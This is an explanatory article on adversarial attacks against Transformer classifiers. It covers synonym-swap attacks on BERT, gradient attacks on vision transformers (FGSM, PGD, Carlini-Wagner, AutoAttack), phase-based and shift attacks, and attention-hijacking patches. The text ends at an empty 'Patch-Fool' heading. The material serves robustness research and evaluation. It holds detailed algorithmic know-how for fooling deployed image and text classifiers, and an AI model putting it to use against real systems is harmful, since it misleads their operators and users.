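# Adversarial Attacks on Text and Vision Transformers

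## How Transformers read text and images, and what an attack changes

An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to a machine-learning model's input that makes the model give a wrong answer while the right answer stays the same. Researchers call the changed input an adversarial example and the change a perturbation. Perturbations are usually small, such as a few words swapped for near-synonyms or pixel changes that a viewer hardly notices. Transformers, the family of neural networks behind most current language models and many image classifiers, make these errors on both text and images.

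A classifier built on BERT, a widely used text Transformer, correctly labels the sentence "This film offers many delights and surprises" as positive. In *BAE*, Garg and Ramakrishnan (2020) replaced "film" with "movie" and "many" with "enough", and the classifier labeled the result negative. The new sentence is slightly less enthusiastic, but few readers would consider it negative.

Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, altered a picture of a ladybug until a vision transformer (ViT), a Transformer that classifies images, labelled it a monarch butterfly. They adjusted the pixel values in 30 small steps. No value moved by more than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is about 13 on the 0-to-255 scale of an ordinary image file.

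### From words and pixels to tokens

BERT and ViT, the usual targets in this research, have nearly the same internal architecture. Both process a sequence of tokens, each represented by a vector of numbers called an embedding. They differ in how they convert raw input into embeddings, and much of the difference between attacking text and attacking images comes from this.

BERT first splits a text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary of 30,000 (*BERT*, 2018). It keeps frequent words whole and splits rarer ones into pieces. *Pretraining without Wordpieces* (2022) gives the example of "lossless", which becomes "loss" and "less", with the second piece marked as continuing a word. The model then looks up each token in an embedding table, which holds one row of 768 numbers per vocabulary entry. It adds two vectors to that row, one for the token's position and one for its text segment. Every sequence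 starts with a special classification token.

A vision transformer has no vocabulary. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) cut an image of height H and width W into N = HW/P² square image patches with sides of P pixels. An image of 224 × 224 pixels with P = 16 yields 196 image patches. Each has 16 × 16 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 768 numbers. The model puts these numbers in a row and multiplies them by a learned matrix E to get the embedding. As in a text transformer, it adds a position vector to each embedding. It also puts a classification token at the front of the sequence, as BERT does.

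Suppose an attacker adds a small change δ to the pixel values p of one image patch. Because the projection is linear, the new embedding is (p + δ)E = pE + δE. Halving the pixel change halves the shift in the embedding, and the attacker can adjust the shift as finely as the image format allows. Text can't be changed this gradually, because replacing a word moves the embedding from one row of the table to another, and the points between rows don't correspond to any word. An attacker may be able to work out which direction in embedding space would do the most damage but find no word in that direction. Garg and Ramakrishnan list this discreteness first among the reasons why adversarial text is harder to produce than adversarial images.

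### Self-attention and the classification head

Once the tokens are vectors, the model passes them through a stack of identical layers. Each layer has two parts, and the first is self-attention, the operation by which every token takes in information from the others. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the Transformer, gave it the form

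Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

The model multiplies the matrix of token vectors by three learned matrices to give each token a query, a key and a value. The dot product of token i's query and token j's key gives a score, and a higher score puts more of token j's value into the new vector for token i. The softmax function turns the scores for token i into positive weights that sum to one, and the new vector is the weighted sum of all the values. Because softmax is exponential, raising one score by 1 multiplies that token's weight, relative to each of the others, by about 2.7.

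The divisor √d, where d is the dimension of the query and key vectors, keeps the scores in a moderate range. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) explains that if the components of the queries and keys are independent, with mean zero and variance one, their dot product has variance d, and dividing by √d brings the variance back to one. With d = 64, unscaled scores would typically spread over a range eight times as wide, and softmax would often put almost all the weight on one token. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that such extreme weights leave very small gradients, which hampers training.

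A layer runs several of these attention operations, called heads, in parallel and combines their results. A feed-forward network, which consists of two linear maps with a non-linear function between them, then processes each token separately. Information therefore passes between tokens only through attention. In BERT and ViT, every token can attend to every other, so a change to one word or image patch can affect every other token within a single layer.

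After the last layer, a classification head takes the classification token's vector as input. In the fine-tuned vision transformer, the head is a single linear layer that produces one score, or logit, per class. A final softmax converts the logits into probabilities, and the model predicts the class with the highest probability.

Dosovitskiy and colleagues took the dimensions of ViT-Base directly from BERT-Base, which has 12 layers, 12 heads and vectors of 768 numbers. BERT-Base has about 110 million parameters and ViT-Base about 86 million. The difference is roughly the size of BERT's embedding table, the one large component that ViT-Base doesn't need.

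### The attack as an optimisation problem

A loss function measures how wrong a prediction is. For classification it is nearly always the cross-entropy, which for a single input is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct class. The loss is about 0.05 when that probability is 0.95, and about 3 when it is 0.05. With two classes, the prediction is wrong when the loss exceeds 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2.

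The gradient of the loss measures how fast the loss changes as each number it depends on increases slightly. Training computes the gradient with respect to the model's weights and adjusts them to lower the loss. An attack on an image keeps the weights fixed, computes the gradient with respect to the input, and adjusts the pixels to raise the loss. For a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, this gradient has 150,528 entries, and a single backward pass through the network computes them all.

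The general aim of an attack on an input x with correct label y is then

maximise L(f(x′), y) over all x′ in S(x)

where f is the model, L the loss and S(x) the set of inputs that the attacker may use in place of x. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) made this set the formal statement of the attacker's power. Everything that separates the text case from the image case can go into its definition, and Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *ART*, a paper on defending both kinds of Transformer, write the two sets next to each other. In slightly adapted notation they are:

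- Images: S(x) = { x′ : ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε }, with all pixel values still between 0 and 1. The ℓ∞ norm ‖·‖∞ is the largest change to any single pixel value, and ε is the perturbation budget.
- Texts: S(x) = { (w′₁, …, w′ₙ) : each w′ᵢ is either the original word wᵢ or a word from its candidate list C(wᵢ) }. The lists typically hold near-synonyms, and many attacks add a check that the whole sentence keeps its meaning.

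The limit ε applies to each pixel value separately, so the attacker may change all 150,528 values by up to ε at once. Changes too faint to notice anywhere in the image can therefore add up to a large effect on the output. The set of texts available to the attacker is finite but enormous. If each word of a 20-word review could stay the same or be swapped for one of 50 candidates, there would be 51²⁰ possible texts, more than 10³⁴.

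Nobody solves either problem exactly in practice. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) notes that finding the true maximum is NP-hard, meaning no efficient general method is known, and describes attacks as ways to approximate it. It also explains that attackers care about whether the label is wrong but maximise the cross-entropy instead, because right-or-wrong is a step function without a usable gradient. Image attacks use the gradient to increase the cross-entropy, either in one step (the fast gradient sign method, FGSM) or in many (projected gradient descent, PGD), while text attacks mostly search through candidate words. Because all of these are approximations, a failed attack does not prove that the set contains no adversarial example.

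An attacker can also look for the smallest perturbation that causes an error. *Advocating for Multiple Defense Strategies against Adversarial Examples* (2020) describes two alternative strategies, maximising the loss under a limit on perturbation size and minimising the perturbation under a condition on the loss. Most robustness figures for Transformers on images come from maximising the loss, because a fixed size limit ε makes models easy to compare.

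### Threat models

An attack result means little without its threat model, a description of what the attacker knows, is allowed to change, and wants to achieve. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's architecture and trained weights, and can therefore compute gradients. In *Breaking BERT*, Subedi, Shah and colleagues (2025) attacked a BERT tweet classifier this way. They used gradients to rank the words of a tweet by their influence on the output, then replaced the most influential ones.

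In a black-box attack, the attacker sees at most the model's outputs. The best-known example for text is TextFooler, introduced in *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019). It is designed for an attacker who can submit texts and see the predicted label and its confidence. TextFooler needs many queries. On IMDB film reviews averaging 215 words, it sent BERT an average of 1,134 queries per review.

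In a transfer attack, the attacker crafts the example on a different model, the surrogate, and hopes that the target makes the same mistake. The attacker can therefore avoid querying the target while crafting the example. Jin and colleagues took IMDB reviews that had fooled BERT and tested them on a small convolutional network that reads words. The network misclassified about 16% of them, but it also misclassifies about 11% of ordinary reviews, so very little of the attack transferred. Transfer was much stronger on SNLI, a collection of short sentence pairs in which the model judges whether one sentence follows from the other. The accuracy of ESIM, a recurrent network, fell from 86.5% on unmodified pairs to 54.6% on pairs that had fooled BERT.

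Attacks also differ in their goals. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model outputs any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce one particular label t. To do so, it minimises the loss for t or raises the logit of t directly, as Zhu and Cangelosi did with the butterfly. The two goals are the same in a task with only two classes, such as positive and negative reviews. A targeted attack is considerably more difficult on ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, because it has 1,000 classes.

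### Measuring the damage

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. In the experiments of Bouri and colleagues, BERT had a clean accuracy of 92.1% on IMDB and a robust accuracy of 10.3% under TextFooler. Jin and colleagues had measured 90.9% and 13.6% for the same model, dataset and attack. Such figures vary with the training run and the sample of reviews. For images, Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk (2021), in *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples*, reported that the Base model with 16-pixel patches had a clean accuracy of 80.3% on ImageNet and a robust accuracy of 0.0% under PGD with ε = 0.062 (about 16/255).

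The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which the attack causes an error. Attackers normally count only inputs that the model got right before the attack, in which case the rate equals (clean accuracy − robust accuracy) / clean accuracy. For Jin and colleagues' two BERT figures, this is (90.9 − 13.6) / 90.9, or about 85%. Papers on attacks often report only this rate. For example, *Vision Transformers* (Cools, Maathuis and van Oers, 2025) reports success rates from 40.04% to 99.97% for adversarial patches on four vision transformers that decide whether a picture shows a person. These patches are small image regions that the attacker may fill with any pixel values.

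Definitions of robust accuracy vary enough to mislead readers. Mahmood and colleagues counted only images that their model had classified correctly before the attack, while the formula in *ART* divides by the whole test set. Under the weaker FGSM attack, Mahmood and colleagues' model still classified 23.1% of the images they counted correctly, which would be about 18.5% of all test images.

### How researchers found adversarial examples

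Attempts to deceive classifiers are older than deep learning. In 2004 Nilesh Dalvi and colleagues noted that spammers could defeat simple spam filters by adding words typical of legitimate mail, and around 2013 Battista Biggio and colleagues used gradients to evade other kinds of classifier. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues found inputs that fool deep image networks and named them "adversarial examples". They searched for the smallest perturbation that made a network output a label of their choice. AlexNet, a leading convolutional network of the time, classified a variety of pictures correctly but labeled them "ostrich" after changes that are hard to see.

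Adversarial errors depend far more on the direction of a change to the input than on its size, so ordinary sensitivity to noise does not explain them. Szegedy and colleagues added random noise to handwritten digits, so strong that people could hardly read them, and the classifier still got 51% right. Adversarial perturbations with about a sixteenth of that noise's standard deviation reduced accuracy to zero. Random testing is very unlikely to find a direction that causes such errors. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) pointed out that linear classifiers have the same weakness, so depth is not the cause.

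Attacks on text followed a few years later, in about 2016. The first ones introduced spelling errors or added and deleted words, and the results often looked unnatural. Synonym replacement arrived in 2018. When Jin and colleagues attacked BERT with TextFooler in 2019, they found almost no earlier work on attacking BERT text classifiers. In 2021, Mahmood and colleagues attacked vision transformers, as did Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues in *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification*. The second group limited white-box perturbations to one grey level per pixel value, the smallest change an ordinary image file can store, and every model they tested lost accuracy.

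## Computing pixel changes from gradients

The simplest white-box attack on images uses the gradient of the loss once. The stronger ones recompute it many times as the image changes.

### One step: the fast gradient sign method

Let g be the gradient of the loss at the original image x. For a small perturbation δ of n pixel values, the loss is approximately linear:

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

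Because the ℓ∞ budget limits each δᵢ separately, the attacker can maximise each term on its own. The largest possible value of gᵢδᵢ is ε|gᵢ|. To reach it, the attacker sets δᵢ to ε where gᵢ is positive and to −ε where it is negative, which gives

x′ = x + ε · sign(g)

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which shifts each pixel value by a fixed amount in the direction given by the sign of its loss gradient. Pixel values with a tiny gradient move as far as those with a large one, because the ℓ∞ norm measures only the largest change, and changing other values by the same amount does not increase it.

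In a linear model, such small changes can add up to a large change in the score. Suppose the model computes the score as a weighted sum of 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 pixel values, the weights have a mean absolute value of 0.01, and ε is 1/255, or one grey level. The sign perturbation shifts the score by 150,528 × 0.01 / 255, or about 5.9. If the score is the difference between the logits of two classes, this shift can lower the probability of the correct class from 95% to 5%.

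If the attacker picks the signs at random instead, most of the contributions cancel. With every weight at ±0.01, the typical shift is √150,528 × 0.01 / 255, or about 0.015. Both perturbations change every pixel value by one grey level, but the one with signs chosen from the gradient is almost 400 times as effective.

For a linear classifier, FGSM finds the worst perturbation within the budget. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* describes a logistic regression model that told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. FGSM raised the error rate to 99% with ε = 0.25, where pixel values range from 0 to 1. The paper argued that deep networks are also close enough to linear for the method to work, and cited FGSM's success against them as evidence.

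Later measurements complicate that argument. Many networks are piecewise linear, so their output is exactly linear within each of a huge number of small regions. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that an image and its FGSM version lie in different regions, and that the network is less linear in the FGSM direction than in a random one. But in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) followed straight lines from images to their adversarial examples and found that the target class's logit rose almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9. Both can be true, since the output can be nearly linear overall along a path that crosses many small regions. The linear approximation therefore gives a good direction, but it's a poor predictor of exactly how the output changes along the way.

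### Many steps: projected gradient descent

Since the gradient changes as the image changes, an attacker usually does better with short steps. Projected gradient descent (PGD) works as follows:

1. Start from a random image within the budget, by adding a random number between −ε and ε to each pixel value of x.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. Move each pixel value by a step size α in the direction of the gradient's sign.
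4. Project the result back into the allowed set. If a pixel value is now more than ε from its original value, return it to the limit, and clip everything to the valid range.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.

The update is xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇L(xᵗ, y))), where Π is the projection. For the ℓ∞ norm, Π clips each pixel to within ε of its original value. If a pixel started at 100 and ε is 4 grey levels, a step that takes it to 105 is clipped to 104. FGSM is the special case of a single step of size ε from the original image.

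PGD could get stuck at a poor local maximum of the loss. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* tested this by running PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended at perturbations far apart from one another, but their final losses were nearly equal, with no outliers. The paper conjectured that no attack based only on gradients would find much higher losses than PGD. However, all the runs maximised the same loss, so their agreement can't rule out that another loss or step rule would do better. PGD has since become the standard attack for testing defences, according to *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025).

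### Searching for the smallest perturbation

Carlini and Wagner looked instead for the smallest perturbation that makes the model choose a target class t. The main version measures size by the ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and solves

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ)

where f(x′) = max(largest logit among the other classes − logit of t, −κ)

With κ = 0, f is positive until the target class has the largest logit. After that, f is zero and only the size of the perturbation is left to reduce. A larger κ requires the target's logit to exceed all the others by a margin.

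The constant c sets the balance between the two terms. If it is too small, the image never changes class, and if it is too large, the perturbation is bigger than necessary. When Carlini and Wagner compared versions of the attack, they used binary search to try 20 values of c for each image, with 10,000 optimisation steps for each value. This took 200,000 gradient computations per image, whereas FGSM needs one. To keep pixel values valid, they wrote each as ½(tanh(w) + 1), which lies between 0 and 1 for any number w, and optimised w.

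The choice of f affected the size of the perturbations. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, their average ℓ2 size was 3.47 with the logit difference and 4.35 with the cross-entropy, for randomly chosen targets. With the cross-entropy, a confident network's probabilities barely respond to small changes near the original image, so the search needs a very large c to make progress. Closer to the adversarial example, the gradient grows by a factor of several hundred thousand, and the same c makes f far outweigh the size term.

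Very small perturbations can disappear when the attacker saves the image, because image files store pixel values as whole numbers. Carlini and Wagner therefore rounded every result, and where rounding undid the attack, they changed one pixel value at a time until it worked again. In an extreme case, they made Inception v3, a convolutional network, misclassify ImageNet pictures by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel.

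### AutoAttack

All these methods have settings, and a badly tuned attack makes a model look more robust than it is. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced many of PGD's failures to its fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss.

The trouble with the cross-entropy is easiest to see in its gradient:

∇L = (p_y − 1)∇z_y + Σ pᵢ∇zᵢ, summed over the wrong classes i

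Here p stands for probabilities, z for logits and y for the correct class. When p_y is very close to 1, all the coefficients are close to zero, and the computer may round the whole gradient to zero. Anyone can bring this about by multiplying a model's logits by 1,000, which changes none of its predictions. Croce and Hein replaced the cross-entropy with the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

DLR = −(z_y − largest other logit) / (largest logit − third-largest logit)

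Multiplying the logits by a constant leaves this ratio unchanged. They combined it with three other ideas in AutoAttack, a package of four attacks with fixed settings:

- **APGD with cross-entropy** is PGD with an automatic step size. It starts with steps of 2ε. At set checkpoints it halves the step if fewer than three-quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stalled, and it then restarts from the best image so far.
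- **Targeted APGD** uses a version of the DLR loss and aims in turn at the nine wrong classes with the highest scores.
- **Targeted FAB** (Fast Adaptive Boundary) looks for the smallest perturbation that crosses the boundary between the correct class and each of nine targets. It treats the boundary as locally flat.
- **Square Attack** is a black-box random search of up to 5,000 queries. It can succeed where gradients are uninformative.

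An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it. Combining them matters because individual attacks sometimes fail badly. One model for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, had a clean accuracy of 81.3% and kept 79.7% under APGD with cross-entropy, but only 40.2% under all four attacks. On another model, FAB caused no errors, while Square Attack cut accuracy from 79.3% to 20.4%. Croce and Hein ran the package on 49 published models without randomised components. Robust accuracy was lower than originally reported for all but one model, and more than 10 percentage points lower for 13.

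AutoAttack is still widely used. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) ran it on 1,024 images per model and described it as a popular benchmark. Croce and Hein proposed it as a minimum test for new defences, since an attack designed for a particular model may find errors that a fixed set of attacks misses.

### From the loss to the pixels of a vision transformer

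These algorithms work on any differentiable classifier, but the architecture affects the gradient. In a ViT, the classification head uses only the classification token's vector, so the gradient is zero for every other token's output from the last layer. The gradient reaches the image patches only through self-attention.

Consider one attention head, in which the output for token i is oᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼvⱼ, where aᵢⱼ is the attention weight from token i to token j and vⱼ is token j's value. Let hᵢ be the gradient of the loss with respect to oᵢ. It passes backwards in two ways:

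- **Through the values.** The gradient with respect to vⱼ is Σᵢ aᵢⱼhᵢ. Tokens that receive a lot of attention therefore tend to receive a lot of gradient.
- **Through the attention weights.** The gradient with respect to the score behind aᵢⱼ is aᵢⱼ(vⱼ − oᵢ)·hᵢ. More attention to token j raises the loss if its value differs from the current average oᵢ in the direction of hᵢ. This part continues to token i's query and token j's key, and from there to both tokens.

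If aᵢⱼ is close to zero, very little gradient gets from token i to token j in that head. Each layer also adds its input to its output, so part of the gradient bypasses the attention operation and reaches the layer below unchanged.

Let p be the pixel values of an image patch and u the gradient with respect to the patch's embedding. The embedding is pE plus a constant, so the gradient with respect to p is uEᵀ. All image patches share the matrix E, but each has its own u, so neighbouring pixels on opposite sides of a patch boundary get their gradients from different u vectors.

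This fits what Bhojanapalli and colleagues saw when they visualized the perturbations. Perturbations computed for vision transformers lined up with the grid of image patches, while those for ResNets, a common family of convolutional networks, showed no such alignment and were less coherent across the image. For both kinds of model, the changes were strongest around the main object.

### One grey level, one step or eight

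The same 2021 study shows how much the choice between one step and many can matter. Bhojanapalli and colleagues attacked 1,000 ImageNet validation images with FGSM and with eight-step PGD, using PGD steps of an eighth of a grey level and a budget of one grey level for both attacks. The following results are robust accuracies for models pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a larger collection of about 13 million images. The number after the slash is the width of an image patch in pixels.

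| Models compared | FGSM: ViT | FGSM: ResNet | PGD: ViT | PGD: ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 and ResNet-101x1 | 31.3% | 33.5% | 10.3% | 10.5% |
| ViT-B/32 and ResNet-50x3 | 36.7% | 42.2% | 15.9% | 13.0% |
| ViT-L/16 and ResNet-101x3 | 40.5% | 44.4% | 16.2% | 14.4% |
| ViT-L/32 and ResNet-152x4 | 41.6% | 47.2% | 24.7% | 13.9% |

Under FGSM the ResNet did better in every pair. Under PGD the ViT did better in three, with the first pair practically tied. Differences of two or three points on 1,000 images could be chance, but in the last pair the ranking reverses by a wide margin.

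Bhojanapalli and colleagues suggested that the ViT's first layer is responsible. It applies one large linear map to each image patch, so even a single gradient probably yields a pattern coordinated over a fairly large region. A ResNet's first gradient is less coordinated, so a single step based on it does less damage. With eight steps, the attacker can correct the pattern, and the ResNet's advantage disappears. They didn't test this explanation separately, for example by changing only the first layer.

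The same effect appears in figures from Mahmood and colleagues, who let each pixel change by up to about 16 grey levels. A large ResNet kept 60.9% of its correct answers under FGSM, and a large ViT kept 29.8%. Both kept 0.0% under PGD, the Carlini-Wagner attack and APGD, so the ResNet's lead under FGSM came from the weakness of that attack.

Robustness rankings among vision transformers can also change with the attack, so comparisons should specify which attack was used. In *Reveal of Vision Transformers Robustness against Adversarial Attacks*, Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and Déforges (2021) attacked 1,000 images that all their models classified correctly. Their smallest ViT resisted ℓ∞ PGD best, but it did worse than a ResNet under FGSM. Under ℓ2 attacks, plain ViTs did better against the Carlini-Wagner method, while hybrids that process local detail differently did better against PGD.

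Gradient attacks have fooled some newer vision transformers less often. *Backbone is All You Need* (2026) attacked detectors of AI-generated images that use large pre-trained vision models as fixed feature extractors, including DINOv2, a ViT trained on unlabeled images. White-box PGD fooled the DINOv2 detector at most 62% of the time. The paper attributes this to DINOv2's stable features, and also mentions its register tokens, extra tokens that reduce extreme values in the attention maps. But the figure comes from PGD alone, and AutoAttack's record suggests that a stronger attack might succeed more often.

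### Changing an image's frequencies

An attacker can also apply gradients to an image's Fourier transform instead of its pixel values. The transform describes the image as a sum of waves, from low frequencies (broad areas of light and dark) to high frequencies (fine texture). Each wave has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its light and dark bands fall.

Kim, Kim and Lee (2022), in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers in the Spectral Perspective*, built an attack that can alter the magnitudes, the phases or the pixels. In all three cases it minimises

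λ · (ℓ2 difference from the original image) − cross-entropy

The conversion from waves back to pixels is differentiable, so the gradient can be backpropagated from the pixels to the magnitudes and phases. Raising λ makes the perturbation smaller. To compare the three versions fairly, Kim and colleagues plotted success rates against the peak signal-to-noise ratio, a measure of image quality in decibels. The root-mean-square change is about 2.6 grey levels at 40 decibels and about 0.8 at 50.

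Pixel changes were the most effective against ResNets, while phase changes were the most effective against ViTs and Swin, a variant that computes attention within local windows. DeiT, a ViT trained partly to imitate a convolutional network, was instead more vulnerable to pixel changes, as ResNets were. This pattern across models did not hold at the highest image qualities, above roughly 45 to 50 decibels.

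In principle, a pixel attack can produce any image that a phase attack can. If the phase attack does better at the same image quality, searching over phases must lead the optimiser to images it misses when searching over pixels. This is another reason not to judge a model by one attack, even one with up to 1,000 optimisation steps.

It is less certain why phase matters so much to vision transformers. The best evidence comes from a test in which Kim and colleagues combined the phases of one image with the magnitudes of another. ViT-B assigned 33.9% of these composites to the class of the image that supplied the phases, and only 0.3% to the class of the image that supplied the magnitudes. For ResNet50, the figures were 2.0% and 0.1%. They also reported that ViT-B reached 85.6% accuracy after they reduced all magnitudes by 90%. This is weaker evidence because multiplying every magnitude by 0.1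 darkens the whole picture equally.

Kim and colleagues also found that the phase attack distorted mainly low frequencies for Transformers and high frequencies for ResNet50. Restricting the attack to the highest frequencies made it stronger against ResNet50 and weaker against ViT-B. This agrees with the common view that convolutional networks depend more on fine texture. But Aldahdooh and colleagues found that perturbations from PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack were concentrated at low frequencies for ResNets and spread across the spectrum for ViTs. The two groups used different attacks and different frequency transforms, so neither pattern is necessarily a fixed property of the architecture.

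### Rotating and shifting the image

Some changes far exceed any small ℓ∞ budget but barely alter how the picture looks. For example, shifting a photograph by four pixels may turn a pixel at the edge of a dark object from black to white.

Bhojanapalli and colleagues tested shifts and rotations with a grid search, which needs no gradient. They combined nine horizontal and nine vertical shifts of up to 16 pixels with 31 rotations of up to 30 degrees, and filled the empty corners with black. This gave 2,511 versions of each image, and the attack succeeded if the model misclassified any of them.

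Both ViTs and ResNets lost accuracy. ViTs with 16-pixel image patches mostly kept their standing relative to the ResNets, but those with 32-pixel patches lost much more accuracy than comparable ResNets. The patch grid stays fixed when the picture moves, so even a small shift changes which pixels each token contains. Bhojanapalli and colleagues had expected large, non-overlapping patches to make ViTs sensitive to shifts smaller than a patch, but the results supported this only for the 32-pixel patches.

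## Attacks that redirect attention

A white-box attacker can directly target a Transformer's attention weights, besides raising the loss. Many of these attacks use an adversarial patch that covers exactly one image patch, which gives the attacker full control over the content of one token.

### How one token can draw the attention of all the others

In a ViT with 196 image patches and a classification token, each query has scores for 197 keys. If all the scores are equal, every key gets a weight of 1/197, or about 0.5%. Suppose the attacker raises the score of one key by s and leaves the others alone. Its weight becomes eˢ / (eˢ + 196):

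| Score advantage s | Weight of the attacked key |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% |
| 2 | 3.6% |
| 5 | 43.1% |
| 8 | 93.8% |
| 10 | 99.1% |

A single change to one key can raise its attention score for nearly every query if the queries lie close together. Suppose d = 64, so the model divides each dot product by 8, and every query has a component of about 10 in some common direction. If the attacker moves the key by 8 in that direction, its score rises by about 10 × 8 / 8 = 10 for every query. If the queries pointed in many different directions, the same move would raise some scores and lower others.

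Once one key gets 99% of the attention weight from every query, all tokens, including the classification token, receive almost the same vector from this head, and the attacker's pixels determine that vector. Information about the rest of the image can still pass through other heads, so controlling one head doesn't guarantee a wrong prediction.

In *Give Me Your Attention* (2022), Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues described this weakness, built an attack that exploits it, and explained why standard gradient attacks often miss it.

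### Why ordinary PGD makes little use of the attention weights

Let X be the matrix of token vectors entering a head, A(X) its attention weights and W the matrix that produces the values. The output is A(X)XW. X appears twice, so the product rule splits the gradient into two parts, which Lovisotto and colleagues write in shorthand as

∇(A(X)XW) = [(∇A(X))X + A(X)·1]W

where 1 is a matrix of ones. The part with ∇A(X) is the gradient through the attention weights, and the other is the gradient through the values.

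Lovisotto and colleagues found that, in several ViT and DeiT models, the gradient through the attention weights was typically about 20 times smaller than the gradient through the values. PGD moves each pixel according to the sign of the total gradient, so the larger part determines most of the signs. The attack therefore mainly changes what the token contributes through its value, almost as if the attention weights were constant.

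The softmax accounts for much of this. If a key has weight a, the derivative of that weight with respect to the key's own score is a(1 − a). This derivative is only 0.005 at a weight of 0.5%, peaks at 0.25 when the weight is 50%, and falls to 0.009 at 99.1%. An attacker starting from an ordinary image therefore gains little at first from raising the score, even though a large enough increase would draw most of the head's attention to that key.

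The factor of 20 does not hold in every layer. Averaged over 100 images, the median ratio was between about 0.03 and 0.08 in the first eight layers of the ViT and DeiT models, but between 0.10 and 0.47 in the twelfth and last layer, where the part of the gradient that passes through the attention weights was only two to ten times smaller. To reach the pixels, however, a gradient must also pass through the early layers, where the imbalance is greatest.

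### When the attack is easy

Lovisotto and colleagues used an artificial setting to study when an attacker can capture attention. They drew token vectors from a normal distribution in which every coordinate had mean μ and variance 1. The query matrix multiplied each vector by −w and the key matrix multiplied it by w. The attacker could change every coordinate of one token by up to ε, and succeeded if at least 95% of the queries gave that token's key a weight of 0.99 or more.

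A smaller ε was enough when w was larger, when the vectors had more dimensions, or when μ was further from zero. Larger weights amplify a change in the token, and more dimensions give the attacker more small changes to add up. Moving μ away from zero separates the cluster of queries from the cluster of keys. The average query has coordinates of −wμ and the average key has coordinates of wμ, so the clusters are 2w|μ| apart in each coordinate, while the spread within each is w. When |μ| is large, all the queries lie in roughly the same direction from any key.

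Trained vision transformers tend to meet these conditions. Their heads have many dimensions (64 in ViT-B), and the normalisation layers before attention add learned offsets, so the inputs do not average to zero. The counterpart of w is the largest singular value of the query-key matrix, which is the most the matrix can stretch a vector. In the first layer, this value was 0.80 for a randomly initialised ViT-B, about 61 for a trained ViT-B and 175 for a trained DeiT-B.

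However, these singular values don't predict which model is easier to attack. DeiT-B had larger values than ViT-B in all six layers that Lovisotto and colleagues listed, but it was much harder to fool.

### The Attention-Fool loss

Because the softmax weakens the gradient, Lovisotto and colleagues defined their loss on the scores before the softmax. For one head, the loss is the average score that all queries give to the attacked key:

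L = (1/n) Σⱼ Bⱼᵢ

where Bⱼᵢ is query j's score for the attacked key i and n is the number of queries. A score always has a derivative of 1 with respect to itself, however small the corresponding weight. The attacker maximises this loss together with the cross-entropy.

The attack, called Attention-Fool, targets all heads and layers at once. It combines their losses with a smooth maximum, log Σ exp(L), which gives the most weight to the heads whose attention is closest to being redirected. Before computing the attention scores, it rescales the queries and keys of each head to an average length of 1. Without this rescaling, ViT-B kept about 80% accuracy under an attack that otherwise left it with 0.1%, probably because the losses of different heads were on incompatible scales. Another version of the loss uses only the classification token's query, since the prediction depends on that token.

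In the main test, the adversarial patch measured 16 × 16 pixels and replaced the image patch in the top left corner. That is 0.5% of a 224 × 224 image and 0.17% of a 384 × 384 image. The following robust accuracies are for 1,000 ImageNet images and 250 PGD steps. With momentum, each step uses a running average of recent gradients. The last column adds the loss for the classification token's query.

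| Model | Clean | PGD | PGD with momentum | With momentum and attention loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-T | 73.5% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ViT-B | 85.0% | 13.5% | 3.1% | 0.1% |
| ViT-B, 384 pixels | 86.4% | 31.2% | 13.2% | 1.9% |
| DeiT-T | 69.4% | 19.8% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| DeiT-B | 82.0% | 36.0% | 16.8% | 13.1% |
| DeiT-B, 384 pixels | 82.0% | 58.8% | 41.7% | 40.6% |
| ResNet50 | 80.6% | 55.1% | 49.0% | n/a |

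The smallest ViT fell to 0% under PGD with momentum alone, so that result doesn't measure the effect of the attention loss. The clearest evidence that the loss helps is the drop from 13.2% to 1.9% on the larger images. On DeiT-B with larger images, the loss improved the attack by only about one point, and for several models momentum mattered more.

Shrinking the adversarial patch to 8 × 8 pixels, a quarter of an image patch, raised ViT-B's robust accuracy from 0.1% to 50.1%. Position made little difference to most of the Transformers, but moving the adversarial patch to the centre reduced ResNet50's accuracy from 49.0% to 31.1%.

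### Patch-Fool and the choice of location

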